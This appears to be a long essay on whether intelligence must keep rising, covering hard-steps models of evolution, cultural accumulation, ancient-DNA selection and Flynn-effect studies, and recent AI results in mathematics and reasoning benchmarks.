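However, self-indication favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years, not intelligence that evolves as easily as possible. It counts only observers who see what we see, including an old planet and no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.

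### Waiting for oxygen

Carter lacked a reason for a delay, and oxygen might provide one. According to *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009), the astrophysicist Mario Livio had suggested that the build-up of oxygen could link the pace of evolution to the life of a star. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; final version February 2025) developed a full alternative with no hard steps. Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets* quotes Mills's explanation that past transitions "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time".

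Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. They offer two other explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with most of the evidence since lost. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned free-living bacteria into the structures that plants and algae use for photosynthesis. They then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived a billion years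 ago and died out, probably nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

The other explanation is that the first lineage to take a step stopped others from following. It might have taken all the available food or space, or changed the environment. For example, life probably began without oxygen and then filled the atmosphere with it, which would make a second origin much harder.

To explain why the steps came so late, Mills and colleagues compare the oxygen each one needed with how much the atmosphere held over time. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, so complex cells and animals were probably impossible for the first 52 per cent of Earth's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen reliably reached such levels only about 400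 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed.

This undermines Carter's reason for rejecting a short evolutionary timescale. If humans could not have breathed during Earth's first 4 billion years, we should not expect them to have appeared then. But oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps, since photosynthesis produced the oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest other conditions for those steps, such as oceans cool enough for the bacteria involved. Researchers also disagree about whether animals appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for them or hundreds of millions of years later.

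Enough oxygen makes humans possible but not likely. Suppose that oxygen reached a sufficient level 400 million years ago and that everything after that had to happen within 1.5 billion years. If a single hard step remained, 27 per cent of the planets that completed it in time would do so within the first 400 million years. Humans could therefore have depended on one extremely unlikely event even if everything before the rise of oxygen was easy.

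Mills and colleagues think the rise of oxygen was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but they accept that a version of Carter's model would still be viable if it too was a lucky event. They don't claim that they have disproved his model or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

### Hanson's reply on the spacing of the steps

Hanson replied in a post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he added to in February 2025. He grants that each step might have had to wait for the right conditions, but objects that the steps are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history and that the typical gap between them is similar to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would explain both facts, because the gaps between steps and the time remaining after the last one would all have the same average length. If geology set the dates instead, he thinks the match would be a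 remarkable coincidence.

Mills and colleagues found that the gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest. They agree that this makes hard steps more plausible. But hard steps produce gaps that are equal only on average. If the dates fell at random, there would be only a one in ten chance that the longest of the four gaps was at most three times the shortest, so the real gaps are more even than the model would usually produce. The average gap also matches the remaining time only roughly, because Mills and colleagues estimate that time at 0.5 to 1.5 billion years.

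Snyder-Beattie (2022) found that hard steps can come in quick succession or in clusters if catastrophes sometimes destroy complex life or evolution runs into dead ends. Uneven gaps would then not rule out hard steps, and earlier researchers may have counted too few of them. The spacing gives some support to Hanson's side because only his model predicts anything about it, but the evidence is weak because it consists of five uncertain dates.

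Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, keep the idea of hard steps but change the list. They argue that the hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to Carter's original pair. Both involve a code that is useless without something to interpret it. Cells, for example, build proteins by reading genes, but the machinery that reads the genes is itself made from instructions in the genes. Neither part works alone, so it is hard to see how both could have evolved gradually. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck.

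They present this as a conjecture and don't estimate how often life gets through. The conjecture would fit the limit of one hard step since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, if that step was language. It would also support Miles's view that language separates humans from other primates.

### The empty sky

Hanson's other objection is that nobody has seen any aliens. Even slow spacecraft could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 100 times older than that. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The filter may consist of many steps, some of which may still lie ahead of us.

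*Life Without Hard Steps?* estimates that such civilisations arise only about once per million galaxies. It argues that if every step up to humans was likely, a later step must be extremely unlikely, and Mills and colleagues don't say what that step could be. The same problem arises for the view that intelligence evolves easily and then keeps increasing until it spreads across the galaxy. At least one part of that account must usually fail, unless aliens are common but hard to see.

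Alien civilisations might exist even though we have detected no signals from them. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that species which advertise themselves tend to get destroyed, or that intelligent species keep quiet for fear of it. These ideas explain the missing signals better than they explain why nobody has settled on Earth, since it would take only one expanding civilisation to settle here.

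Hanson and colleagues think there is a selection effect here too. A civilisation that expands at close to the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so others could see it coming only for a short time. It would also prevent new civilisations from evolving in the places it took. Observers like us would therefore usually see an empty sky even if such civilisations existed. Hanson and colleagues estimate that these civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, but that figure depends on their assumption that hard steps govern when civilisations appear, which Mills and colleagues dispute.

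The lack of any visible alien civilisations is fairly good evidence that civilisations rarely spread through a galaxy like ours. It is weaker evidence that intelligence rarely evolves, because intelligent species might die out, stay at home or be unable to travel between stars. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the Self-Indication Assumption favours explanations of this kind, since they allow many more observers like us to exist.

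### A test on other planets

Other planets could provide better evidence than Earth's history, because humans would exist whether or not life had started on them. Mills and colleagues propose studying the gases in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars:

| What astronomers might find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Gases produced by life are rare | The origin of life is a hard step |
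| Signs of life are common, but atmospheres rich in oxygen are rare | Photosynthesis that releases oxygen, or the build-up of oxygen, is a hard step |
| Signs of life are common, and older planets have more oxygen | Neither was a hard step |
| Signs of technology are common on old enough planets | There were no hard steps before technology |

Studying the atmospheres could settle only part of the dispute. Plenty of oxygen on old planets would support Mills and colleagues' account of the delay, but life there might still be no more intelligent than algae. Evidence about intelligence would have to come from signs of technology, which could be missing even if intelligence is common, for instance because civilisations don't last long.

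### Why the timing implies no further rise

Even if astronomers confirmed one of these accounts, that would not show that intelligence must rise above the human level. In Carter's model, humans come last only because the calculation stops at the first observers. The selection effect guarantees that every step leading to us happened in time, but not that any later step will. Suppose that evolving a much more intelligent species would take another hard step, with an expected wait of 56 billion years, ten times Earth's habitable period. The chance that it would happen in the remaining 1.1 billion years would be about 2 per cent.

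The account without hard steps does not predict a further rise in intelligence either. It explains how rising oxygen made animals and then humans possible, but it identifies no future environmental change that would make a greater intelligence possible or favour its evolution. People might build a greater intelligence long before geology made any difference. Hanson thinks that if humans ever become visible across space, this will probably happen in far less than a million years. His forecast is about technology, and the dates of oxygen and early animals can't show whether it will come true.

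## What 300,000 years of human history show

Human history is the only record of what happens to intelligence once a technological species exists, and it is very short. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 0.008 per cent of the history of life. Farming has existed for only the last 4 per cent of those 300,000 years, and industry for less than 0.1 per cent.

A record of 300,000 years is too short to reveal a trend that lasts for millions of years. In Gingerich's series of skulls, brains hardly changed in size for about 800,000 years and then grew. Anyone who saw only 300,000 years of that stable period might have concluded that brains had stopped growing for good.

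The historical record is better evidence about culture, because some societies developed independently. People in the Americas had almost no contact with people in Eurasia for more than 10,000 years, yet farming, cities and writing arose in both places. History also shows that a species can become far more powerful without a larger brain, since human brains have not grown in the past 10,000 years.

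### How groups come to know more than their members

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their power less to individual cleverness than to learning from one another. People copy useful practices, often without knowing why they work, and sometimes improve them, which produces cumulative culture.

One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless it is prepared correctly. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it without following the full preparation, grew weaker, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The case shows how little a large brain helps without local knowledge, although starving men are a poor test of what clever people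 could work out with enough time.

If knowledge accumulates through copying, the number of people who learn from one another should matter. Henrich made this precise in a 2004 model. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, so a few learners do unusually well. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by:

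change in average skill = β(ln N + 0.577) − α

A larger population is more likely to contain someone who surpasses the teacher, so skill grows above a certain population size and declines below it. If α is eight times β, the threshold is about 1,700 people. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it is about 4,600. A population of 4,000 could therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even though its members were as intelligent as anyone else.

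Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Their tools were much simpler than those on the mainland. Older layers of Tasmanian sites contain bone tools and fish remains, but both disappear several thousand years before European contact. Henrich concluded that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

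Other researchers doubt that people forgot any skills. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on environment than on population size, since people with a riskier food supply need more elaborate equipment. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more energy for less work. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and his colleagues argued more broadly that the archaeological evidence for a link between population size and cultural complexity is weak.

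Evidence from elsewhere partly supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and his colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at keeping the complicated net design. Ten societies are a small sample and a game lasts minutes, so neither result settles what happened in Tasmania. But in both Read's explanation and Henrich's, technology became simpler without people becoming less intelligent.

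### Hanson's growth modes

Over the long run, gains have far outweighed losses. In a paper from 2000, Hanson fitted curves to estimates of total world output over the past two million years. He found that three periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, fit the estimates well:

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
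| Industry | 6.3 years |

Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunter-gatherer economies, and industrial economies about 140 times as fast as farming ones. Hanson tentatively suggested that another mode of growth might follow. If it sped up growth by a similar factor, world output would double every 9 to 16 days.

That forecast extrapolates from only two transitions. The early figures are also rough, because nobody recorded what hunter-gatherers produced, and researchers infer it from guesses about population. Even the industrial figure comes from the fitted curve, and the world economy has not yet grown that fast. In later writing Hanson usually gives about 15 years. The broad pattern does not depend on these details, since growth has plainly been much faster under industry than under farming, and much faster under farming than before it.

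World output is not a measure of intelligence, however. If a population doubles and everyone lives as before, output doubles too, and most growth before industrialisation came from population growth. Output per person has risen greatly since then, but people got richer by using machines, fuels, institutions and methods that others had developed.

Whether growing collective capability counts as growing intelligence depends on whether the agent is a society or an individual. Humanity as a whole can achieve far more goals than it could 50,000 years ago, so if a whole society can be an agent, it has become much more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition. Without books, tools and colleagues, a single modern person may do no better than a hunter-gatherer, and would probably do worse in a desert. People who cite human progress as evidence that intelligence keeps rising therefore need to say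 whether they mean societies or individual minds. The evidence for societies is strong, but it shows people adding to a shared stock of knowledge, which can also shrink, as the Tasmanian dispute illustrates.

### Are humans close to the minimum?

Bostrom thinks the human level of intelligence is nowhere near a peak. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". His reasoning can be set out as follows:

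1. Intelligence rose gradually among human ancestors.
2. Below some level of intelligence, a species cannot start a technological civilisation.
3. The first species to reach that level will start one, and will do so quickly compared with the pace of evolution.
4. So that species will still be close to the minimum when its civilisation begins.

The argument is unconvincing because civilisation did not follow soon after the human brain evolved. *Homo sapiens* lived for roughly 290,000 years, or about 10,000 generations of 29 years each, before anyone farmed. If natural selection had raised intelligence by only a thousandth of a standard deviation per generation, the total increase would have been ten standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and on an IQ test it is 15 points. If early humans already had the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, they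 had plenty of time to rise far above it before farming began.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that early *Homo sapiens* had not yet reached the minimum, so the wait was much shorter than 290,000 years. Klotz dates clear evidence of symbolic thought and complex tools to about 77,000 years ago. Simon Neubauer and his colleagues reported in 2018 that the human brain reached its modern rounded shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, long after it had reached its modern size.

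But a very late change in the brain is unlikely, because farming began independently in south-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and several other regions. The ancestors of New Guineans had separated from those of the other farmers by about 50,000 years ago. Unless the intelligence needed for farming evolved separately in each region, the common ancestors of all these farmers already had it more than 1,000 generations before anyone farmed.

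A change in climate better explains when farming began. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The climate was dry, the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well, and temperatures could change sharply within decades, so a crop that suited one generation might fail the next. About 11,600 years ago, the climate became warmer and much steadier. Farming then began in several distant regions within a few thousand years, which would be an unlikely coincidence if it began because each population had finally become intelligent enough.

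Climate can't be the whole explanation either. Archaeologists know of no farming during an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, although *Homo sapiens* already existed. Perhaps there were too few people, or they had not yet accumulated enough knowledge about plants, as Henrich's account would suggest. Perhaps their brains differed from ours. Two warm periods are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

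The long wait before civilisation weakens Bostrom's argument but doesn't show that his conclusion is false. Humans could still be near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation if their intelligence stopped rising during that wait, and the lack of brain growth fits that possibility. But there may be no single minimum, because a less intelligent species that lived in larger, better connected groups might also start one. Even if a species has only just enough intelligence to start a civilisation, that doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go. Bostrom's argument gives a good reason not to assume that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, but it falls well short of showing that anything more intelligent will arise.

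### Miles's ceiling

Bostrom sees the start of civilisation as a threshold that humans only just crossed, but Miles sees it as the point at which natural intelligence everywhere in the universe stops rising.

Miles argues that only small groups can keep cheating under control. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, but chimpanzees, which are cleverer and better at cheating one another, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Humans escaped this limit on group size when their brains became complex enough for shared concepts, which let thousands of strangers cooperate. From then on, culture rather than genes held groups together. Miles concludes that natural selection had nothing left to act on, so intelligence stayed at the level it had reached.

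He expects the same to happen on other planets. Aliens might have much better technology, he thinks, but their average IQ would be about 100, the same as ours. His ceiling applies only to minds that natural selection produces, so it does not limit machines.

Culture can create natural selection as well as remove it, so the rise of culture doesn't show that selection ended. Selection needs inherited differences that affect how many surviving children people have, but a custom can produce that effect as well as a predator can. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people who could digest milk as adults. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, notes that this ability was not favoured in the same way where dairy animals were unimportant in the diet.

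Miles could be right about intelligence even if he is wrong about selection in general. In a given society, the ability to digest milk might help people leave more descendants while intelligence makes no difference. To find out whether selection stopped acting on intelligence, geneticists can now look for evidence in the DNA of people who lived after culture became dominant.

### What ancient DNA shows

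*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) compares DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, most of it newly sequenced, with DNA from 6,438 people of recent times. The work comes from geneticist David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

Genetic variants become more or less common for many reasons, including migration and chance. To isolate selection, the researchers used how genetically similar individuals were to predict how common each variant should be in each population. They then checked whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common over thousands of years, beyond what ancestry could explain, selection had probably favoured it.

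They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 per cent, and they project at least 3,800 in all. Many of the clearest cases involve immunity, blood and metabolism. Hawks had argued since 2007 that human evolution accelerated in the past 40,000 years, because farming and migration exposed people to new conditions and larger populations produced more mutations. He takes the new results as confirmation, along with a smaller study of about 1,800 ancient genomes from East Asia, which he reports found 40 variants under selection. Miles's claim that evolution stopped once culture began is therefore wrong as a general statement.

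For intelligence, the researchers had to use polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants, each weighted by how strongly it goes with some trait in people alive today. Akbari and colleagues calculated such scores for the ancient people and followed the averages through time:

| Trait that the score predicts today | Change in the average score over 10,000 years |
|---|---|
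| Household income | up 1.12 standard deviations |
| Results on intelligence tests | up 0.74 |
| Years of schooling | up 0.63 |
| Body fat | down 1.04 |
| Brain volume | no detectable change |

Most of the rise in the scores for income, test results and schooling took place before about 2,000 years ago. The rises were spread across so many variants that they disappeared only when the researchers removed between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome from the analysis.

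Hidden differences in ancestry have biased earlier studies of this kind, so Akbari and colleagues checked their results in several ways. When they corrected for ancestry, an apparent change in the height score vanished, but the rise in the schooling score remained. The rise also appeared when they weighted the variants by their effects in East Asians, whose ancestry follows different patterns, and more weakly when they used effects measured within families.

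### What the scores leave out

A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in a score predicts a smaller rise in intelligence than 0.74 standard deviations, or 11 IQ points. If the score accounts for 5 per cent of the differences in test results between living people, its correlation with those results is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. The predicted rise is then 0.74 × 0.22, or about 0.17 standard deviations, which is about 2.5 IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger if variants that the score misses changed in the same way, or smaller if the score does not work for ancient people.

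There are good reasons to doubt that the genetic score for schooling works well for ancient people. Nobody went to school or took an intelligence test for most of the past 10,000 years, and a variant that helps a modern child stay in education might have done something different for a Bronze Age herder. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the part of the score that reflects cognitive ability from the part that reflects other traits, such as personality. Both parts had risen, and they could not tell which one selection had favoured. The variants behind the rise also overlap heavily with those behind the fall in body fat, so selection on metabolism might have raised the scores for intelligence as a side effect.

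Polygenic scores partly measure upbringing too. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* compares 1,095 children with both of their parents. A child whose education score was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. The difference fell by about a third, to 0.22, after the researchers accounted for the parents' own scores. Some of the apparent effect of a child's genes probably came from the parents' genes, which affect the home they provide.

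Hawks adds that the variants in a score are often only markers near the variants that affect the trait, and the link between the two can differ between populations. The scores can therefore mislead when used to compare traits across populations, ancient or modern. The method also assumes that selection on each variant was steady, so it can miss changes of direction. Akbari and colleagues found some of these changes by dividing the record into periods. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent of gene copies between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent.

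The ancient DNA is therefore strong evidence that selection continued, but only moderate evidence that it favoured anything like intelligence. It does not support the idea that selection always favours higher intelligence. If the intelligence score had risen at the same rate throughout the 290,000 years before farming, it would have gained more than 21 standard deviations, which is implausible. The rise seems to have been limited to a particular period, and it had largely stopped by Roman times.

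### Selection in modern populations

Researchers can use birth records to measure selection in the present. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated genetic scores for education for Icelanders and compared them with the national genealogy. For each standard deviation increase in score, women had 0.084 fewer children on average and had their first child about seven months later. The effect on men was similar but weaker. Women with higher scores had fewer births in their twenties but made up for them after the age of 30, so almost all of the shortfall came from births to very young parents.

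The average genetic score for education fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. That is tiny within a lifetime, but at the same pace it would take only about 630 years to cancel the 10,000-year rise that Akbari and colleagues found in their schooling score. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different studies. The Icelandic score explains less than 4 per cent of the differences in education between people, and Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

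Britain shows the same general pattern. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children, in both the participants' generation and their parents'. The effects were small. They were strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and were reversed among older parents.

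Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with economics. People with higher earning power can better afford children, but they also give up more income when they take time off to raise them. In their model, the lost income matters most to poorer people and single parents, while for richer people the two effects roughly balance. If the model is right, the direction of selection depends on wages, childcare and family life, and a change in any of these could reverse it.

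The link between education and family size varies between times and places. In the United States, *The Bell Curve Revisited* estimates that people born in 1919 with 10 years of schooling had 3.6 children on average and those with 15 years had 3.5, and that the gap widened in later generations. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that education and family size are linked in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar results from several Nordic countries. Among Icelandic men, more schooling also went with slightly more children once Kong and colleagues had adjusted for the genetic score.

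These studies undermine Miles's reason for a ceiling, because some of the differences in how many children people have in highly cultural societies are still associated with their genes. They also don't support the expectation that biological intelligence will keep rising, since the scores associated with education have recently been falling. Both the claim of a ceiling and the claim of a continued rise treat as permanent something that seems to change with circumstances. Even if there is a ceiling now, it may last only while certain social conditions hold.

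### The rise and fall of test scores

While the genetic scores fell slightly, results on intelligence tests rose sharply. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013. Gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning and smaller on tests of knowledge such as vocabulary. On one abstract test, the average score of Dutch military recruits rose about 20 points in the 30 years to 1982.

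Genes can't have changed so fast. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *education genes linked to lower fertility are declining*, the change in Iceland's education score corresponds to a loss of about 0.04 IQ points per decade. The average gain on tests was 70 times as large. Even if the true genetic decline were several times larger than estimated, changes in the environment would have outweighed it.

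Longer schooling is one likely cause. Norway added two years to compulsory education district by district from the 1950s to the 1970s, which let Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compare boys who had stayed at school longer with boys who had not. They estimated in 2012 that each extra year raised IQ at age 19 by 3.7 points. Better nutrition, fewer childhood infections, smaller families and work that demands more abstract thinking may also have contributed, though researchers disagree about how much each did.

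Flynn doubted that people had become more intelligent in the everyday sense. If a gain of 2.8 points per decade reflected general intelligence, the average person of a century ago would score about 72 by today's standards, close to the level that clinicians associate with intellectual disability. Yet those people ran farms, businesses and governments. The gains more probably reflect greater practice with the kind of abstract puzzle used in the tests. Skill at such puzzles is useful in a technological society, but it is narrower than general intelligence.

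In several rich countries the gains have since stopped or reversed. The average score of Danish recruits fell by about 1.5 points between 1998 and 2004, roughly as much as it had risen in the previous ten years. In Norway, the average rose by nearly 3 points from men born in 1962 to those born in 1975, then fell by about the same amount for men born around 1990.

In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used the Norwegian records to test whether the decline was genetic. If less intelligent parents were having more children, the national average would fall, but this would not make younger brothers score lower on average than their older brothers, because both inherit their genes from the same two parents. Yet Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the full rise and the full decline when they compared brothers born in different years, so something that changed between the brothers' childhoods must have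 caused both. The comparison also rules out immigration as the main cause, since brothers belong to the same family. It does not identify what changed, but suggestions include schooling, reading habits and children's screen time.

The reversal varies across abilities. Elizabeth Dworak and her colleagues examined the scores of almost 400,000 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning and for completing patterns and series, but rose for mentally rotating objects. The participants were volunteers, so changes in who chose to take the test may explain part of this. If the results are right, whether Americans' intelligence rose or fell in those years depends on the task.

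## Whether machines can and must surpass human intelligence

Human genes and test scores have changed slowly and in both directions. Computers have improved so much faster that anything far more intelligent than humans is likely to be a machine, at least for the next few centuries. Evidence that machines can surpass humans has to come from physics and engineering. Showing that machines must surpass humans also requires a reason to think people will keep building better ones.

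### What limits a brain and what limits a computer

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and for most of history people had to find the food to supply that power. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. Computers get less out of each watt than brains do on many tasks, so the data centre is not 5 million times as intelligent as a person. But the energy limit on one brain clearly does not apply to machines.

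Signals in brains are slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres per second, so a signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 cm long. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 250 km. Doubling the speed of an insulated nerve fibre requires roughly doubling its diameter, which quadruples its cross-section. The thicker fibre pushes other cells further apart, so their signals have to travel further.

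Birth limits brain size too, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Humans partly avoid this limit because their brains do most of their growing after birth. Computers don't have this limit, since engineers can keep adding processors to a data centre.

Some limits come from trade-offs between abilities. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that improving one mental ability often makes another worse. A well-known case is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian with an extraordinarily detailed memory, who found faces hard to recognise because their expressions kept changing. Machines have trade-offs too. A neural network trained on a new task can lose its skill at an old one, and a program that answers quickly has less time to check its work. But engineers can keep a copy of the earlier network, or give each task to a different program.

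Computers still have physical limits. Light travels only 10 cm during one cycle of a chip running at 3 billion cycles a second, so the parts of a large machine have to wait for one another. Chips also produce heat, which is the main reason their cycles have barely sped up since the mid-2000s. Money, electricity and training data can run short as well. But these limits are all far beyond the human brain's. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich consider it foolish to suppose that nothing could surpass human intelligence, because evolution has so restricted the brain's speed, memory and computing power.

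Better hardware is not the same as more intelligence, though. A warehouse of pocket calculators could do more arithmetic per second than any person, but it couldn't plan a holiday.

### Chollet's argument about surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible, because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. He also pointed out that many influential scientists had high but not extraordinary IQs, and that science seemed to advance at a steady pace even though the number of scientists had grown enormously.

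If he is right, extra intelligence will bring smaller and smaller gains once something else limits progress. Suppose that a tenth of the time needed to design a better AI system is spent waiting for experiments to finish. A machine that did everything else 100 times as fast would finish the job only about nine times as fast, and no machine, however clever, could finish it more than ten times as fast.

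Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that differences between brains still matter enormously. Psychologists in the twentieth century raised chimpanzees in their own homes, but the animals never learned to say more than a few words. Human surroundings are of little use without a brain that can use them. AI systems also share many of these surroundings. They can read human writing and use human tools, and thousands of copies can work on a problem together.

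Chollet's argument is more convincing against a sudden explosion than against machines surpassing humans at all. Even if bottlenecks limited researchers to a tenfold gain in speed, that would still be a large gain. His essay also predates modern language models, so he could not consider how much of human culture a machine can absorb from text.

### Why engineers did not have to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom imagined re-running evolution in a single year, which would be like running 10^34 neurons at normal speed. They estimated that this would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or between a thousandth of an operation and 10 billion operations per second for each neuron.

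A year lasts about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the low figure comes to at least 3 × 10^38 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Re-running evolution would take about 600 billion times as many, even by the low figure. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach the low figure in about 17 years and the high one in about 35. Growth that fast has depended on rapid increases in spending, which cannot continue for decades.

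AI has advanced anyway because engineers found a more efficient way to produce some of the same abilities. Natural selection works on random changes, and it may take an animal's whole lifetime to show whether a change was useful. Training a neural network measures how wrong each answer is, then calculates how to adjust billions of connections to make the next answer less wrong.

Language models also learn from something early animals did not have, an enormous collection of human text. They learn mostly by predicting the next word in this text, so they can pick up facts and methods that people took thousands of years to work out. The resources evolution needed to produce intelligence are therefore a poor guide to the resources AI needs. But engineers could not have built these systems this way without human writing, so the systems are also poor evidence that intelligence arises easily.

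A system that only imitates human text should do about as well as the people who wrote it, or perhaps as well as the best of them in each field. Machines can exceed that level by learning from results. In 2017 the company DeepMind trained a program called AlphaGo Zero on the board game Go by having it play against itself, without using any human games. It beat an earlier version that had defeated one of the world's best players. Developers now use a similar method to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This method is harder to apply to questions such as whether a novel is good or a new law will work.

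### What machines could do by late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had by then replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise. The test is now too easy to show how much more the best systems could improve.

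ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday learning. It is the latest version of a test Chollet created, and consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way.

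On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. The lower score is better for comparing models. Since the model was the same in both tests, the gap between the scores supports Chollet's view that intelligence depends partly on surroundings. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

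A newer result is more impressive but harder to interpret. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the inputs for which a certain function equals zero, called its zeros. It states that every zero is either a negative even number or a complex number with a real part of 1/2, and it matters because the zeros describe how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. The attempt did raise the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

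On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations connected with Lean, a programming language for checking proofs step by step, certified the proof as correct within a day, and that its formal version is about 17 million lines long.

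Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writes that the proof seemingly shows AI making scientific discoveries on its own. But Alpöge says he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the more general version that he also claims to have proved. A separate study claiming to prove the hypothesis appeared on the same day. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof made with Claude.

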